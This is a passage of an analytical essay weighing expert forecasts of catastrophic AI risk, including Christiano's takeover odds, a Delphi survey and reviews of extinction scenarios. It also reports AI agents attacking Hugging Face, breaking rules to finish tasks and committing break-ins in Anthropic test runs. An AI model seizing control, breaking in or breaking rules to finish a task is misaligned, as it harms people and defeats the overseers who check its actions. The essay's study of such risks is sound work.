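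*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT and the University of Queensland, covers harm closer to the kind in the claim. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome if current trends continue. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent.

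The researchers warn that the 18 categories overlap, so it would be a mistake to combine their figures as if the risks were independent. With a chance of exactly 10 per cent for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10 per cent if they all described the same event. The true combined figure could lie anywhere in between, or higher if some individual risks are well above 10 per cent.

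The definition is also broad. An expert who expected a cyberattack to cost $100 billion and kill nobody should have given the same answer as one who expected a million deaths. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said that an industry such as nuclear power would treat a risk at this level as intolerable, but the nuclear industry has already had a catastrophe by this definition. Japan's government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at around $190 billion, although radiation killed very few people. The participants may also be more worried than other well-informed people because they specialise in AI risk.

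### Forecasts from late 2026

Some well-placed people give higher figures than most of the surveys, over much shorter periods. Paul Christiano co-invented the training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces a lecture he gave in Toronto on 9 November, in which he said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, so he hopes the real figure is much lower.

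Christiano has no quantitative model behind these numbers and said that any figure is a subjective opinion. A week later he put the risk for the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), citing Gizmodo, gives his September estimates for a catastrophic loss of control as 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. A constant risk of 4 per cent a year would come to about 11.5 per cent over three years, so in September he already expected the annual risk to rise.

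He had reasons to revise his estimate. AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also said they now complete around 40 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's freelance projects acceptably, compared with less than 2 per cent a year earlier. That would be a large jump from 15.8 per cent in mid-2026. These facts mainly concern ability rather than direction. On direction, he argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control, and a takeover would require both.

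He told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That implies each of those people had more than about a 20 per cent chance of dying in one. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, and the threshold is slightly lower because an AI accident would kill some people who would otherwise have died of cancer. His argument about a takeover doesn't establish a chance that high, because he said only that many people would be reasonably likely to die during a takeover or soon afterwards.

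Other people find it hard to check his reasoning. Infobae reports his account of three METR researchers who spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion but could not publish the results. It also cites Gizmodo's point that a sense of urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo considered it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation. AI companies that want to sell a product have the opposite incentive.

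Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* (2026). The article also summarises a ranking of disasters by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who considers it more likely that AI would speed up humanity's self-destruction through unemployment, misinformation, political division and the loss of real relationships. He thinks an AI told to make paper clips would run into planning rules and lawsuits long before it could remake the planet. Like many other sceptics, he doesn't give percentages, so headlines tend to feature people who give alarming ones.

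A year without an AI takeover would do little to settle the dispute over how likely one is. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover a 10 per cent chance in the next year, another gives it 0.1 per cent, and an observer trusts them equally. If no takeover happens, the observer should still give the first forecaster about a 47 per cent chance of being right. It would take several years for it to become clear which forecaster was more likely right, unless they also made predictions about smaller events in the meantime.

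### The literature behind the numbers

Forecasters' estimates can be no better than the arguments they rely on. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to find their unstated assumptions. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and got 233 results. Removing duplicates and off-topic papers left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

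They found a fragmented literature with many bold claims that the evidence often didn't support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware. One, for example, predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". Few discussed the infrastructure such an AI would need, the power of large technology companies, or how people and governments would respond.

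The criticism is fair to arguments that go from a clever machine to a helpless world without explaining the steps between. It has less force against the claim about human-like interaction, which doesn't require consciousness. A conclusion can also be true even if many papers argue for it badly. Bareis and his co-authors included only peer-reviewed work listed in the two databases, which left out many influential reports and books. Their search also predates the agent experiments and break-ins of 2025 and 2026. They say the scenarios can't be proved or disproved. That may be true of a whole scenario, but researchers can test parts of one, such as whether agents break rules to finish a task.

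One recommendation is to pay less attention to the worst conceivable outcome and more to how institutions actually use AI. This fits cases in which harm depended on who had given an AI agent access and who was monitoring it. But a regulator who looked only at present uses might miss a danger that appears when systems become more capable.

In November 2026, researchers published a larger review that counted complete scenarios of catastrophe. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that they checked 3,184 documents and kept 58 works that described at least one full path to extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. From these they drew 95 scenarios in eight categories. The review seems to be the one described in *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute. For that project, researchers searched academic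 databases and the Alignment Forum for works that set out causes and mechanisms, and excluded those that only cited other people's scenarios. They also invited experts to suggest works they had missed.

RBC-Ukraine sorts the scenarios into three groups. It attributes 60 to AI taking control of the future, one to power passing to a few people, and three to AI making people more destructive. These add up to 64, not 95, so the breakdown is unreliable. Even a correct count would not measure likelihood, as the review points out. Inventing ten variations on a takeover is easier than finding evidence for one. The experts in the MIT study put weapons and cyberattacks among their greatest concerns.

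The review is more useful for finding gaps. Fewer than one in fifty of the documents contained a full path, although many of the rest may have been irrelevant search results. Each path the reviewers wrote out gives other researchers specific steps to test. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a co-author, hopes this will help people spot early signs of danger.

### Harm to fewer people

None of these surveys covered how likely AI agents are to kill or ruin, say, a hundred people. Test records provide some evidence about harm on that scale, but less than their size suggests. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found break-ins but no known death, injury or ruin. When no such case appears in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/n, which here is one in 47,000. If people gave agents a million comparable tasks a day, the record would be consistent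 with up to about 21 cases of severe harm a day.

The real rate is probably far lower, since most office work doesn't involve hacking. But even a rate of one in a billion tasks would mean a case every two or three years at a million tasks a day, and about every ten days at a hundred million.
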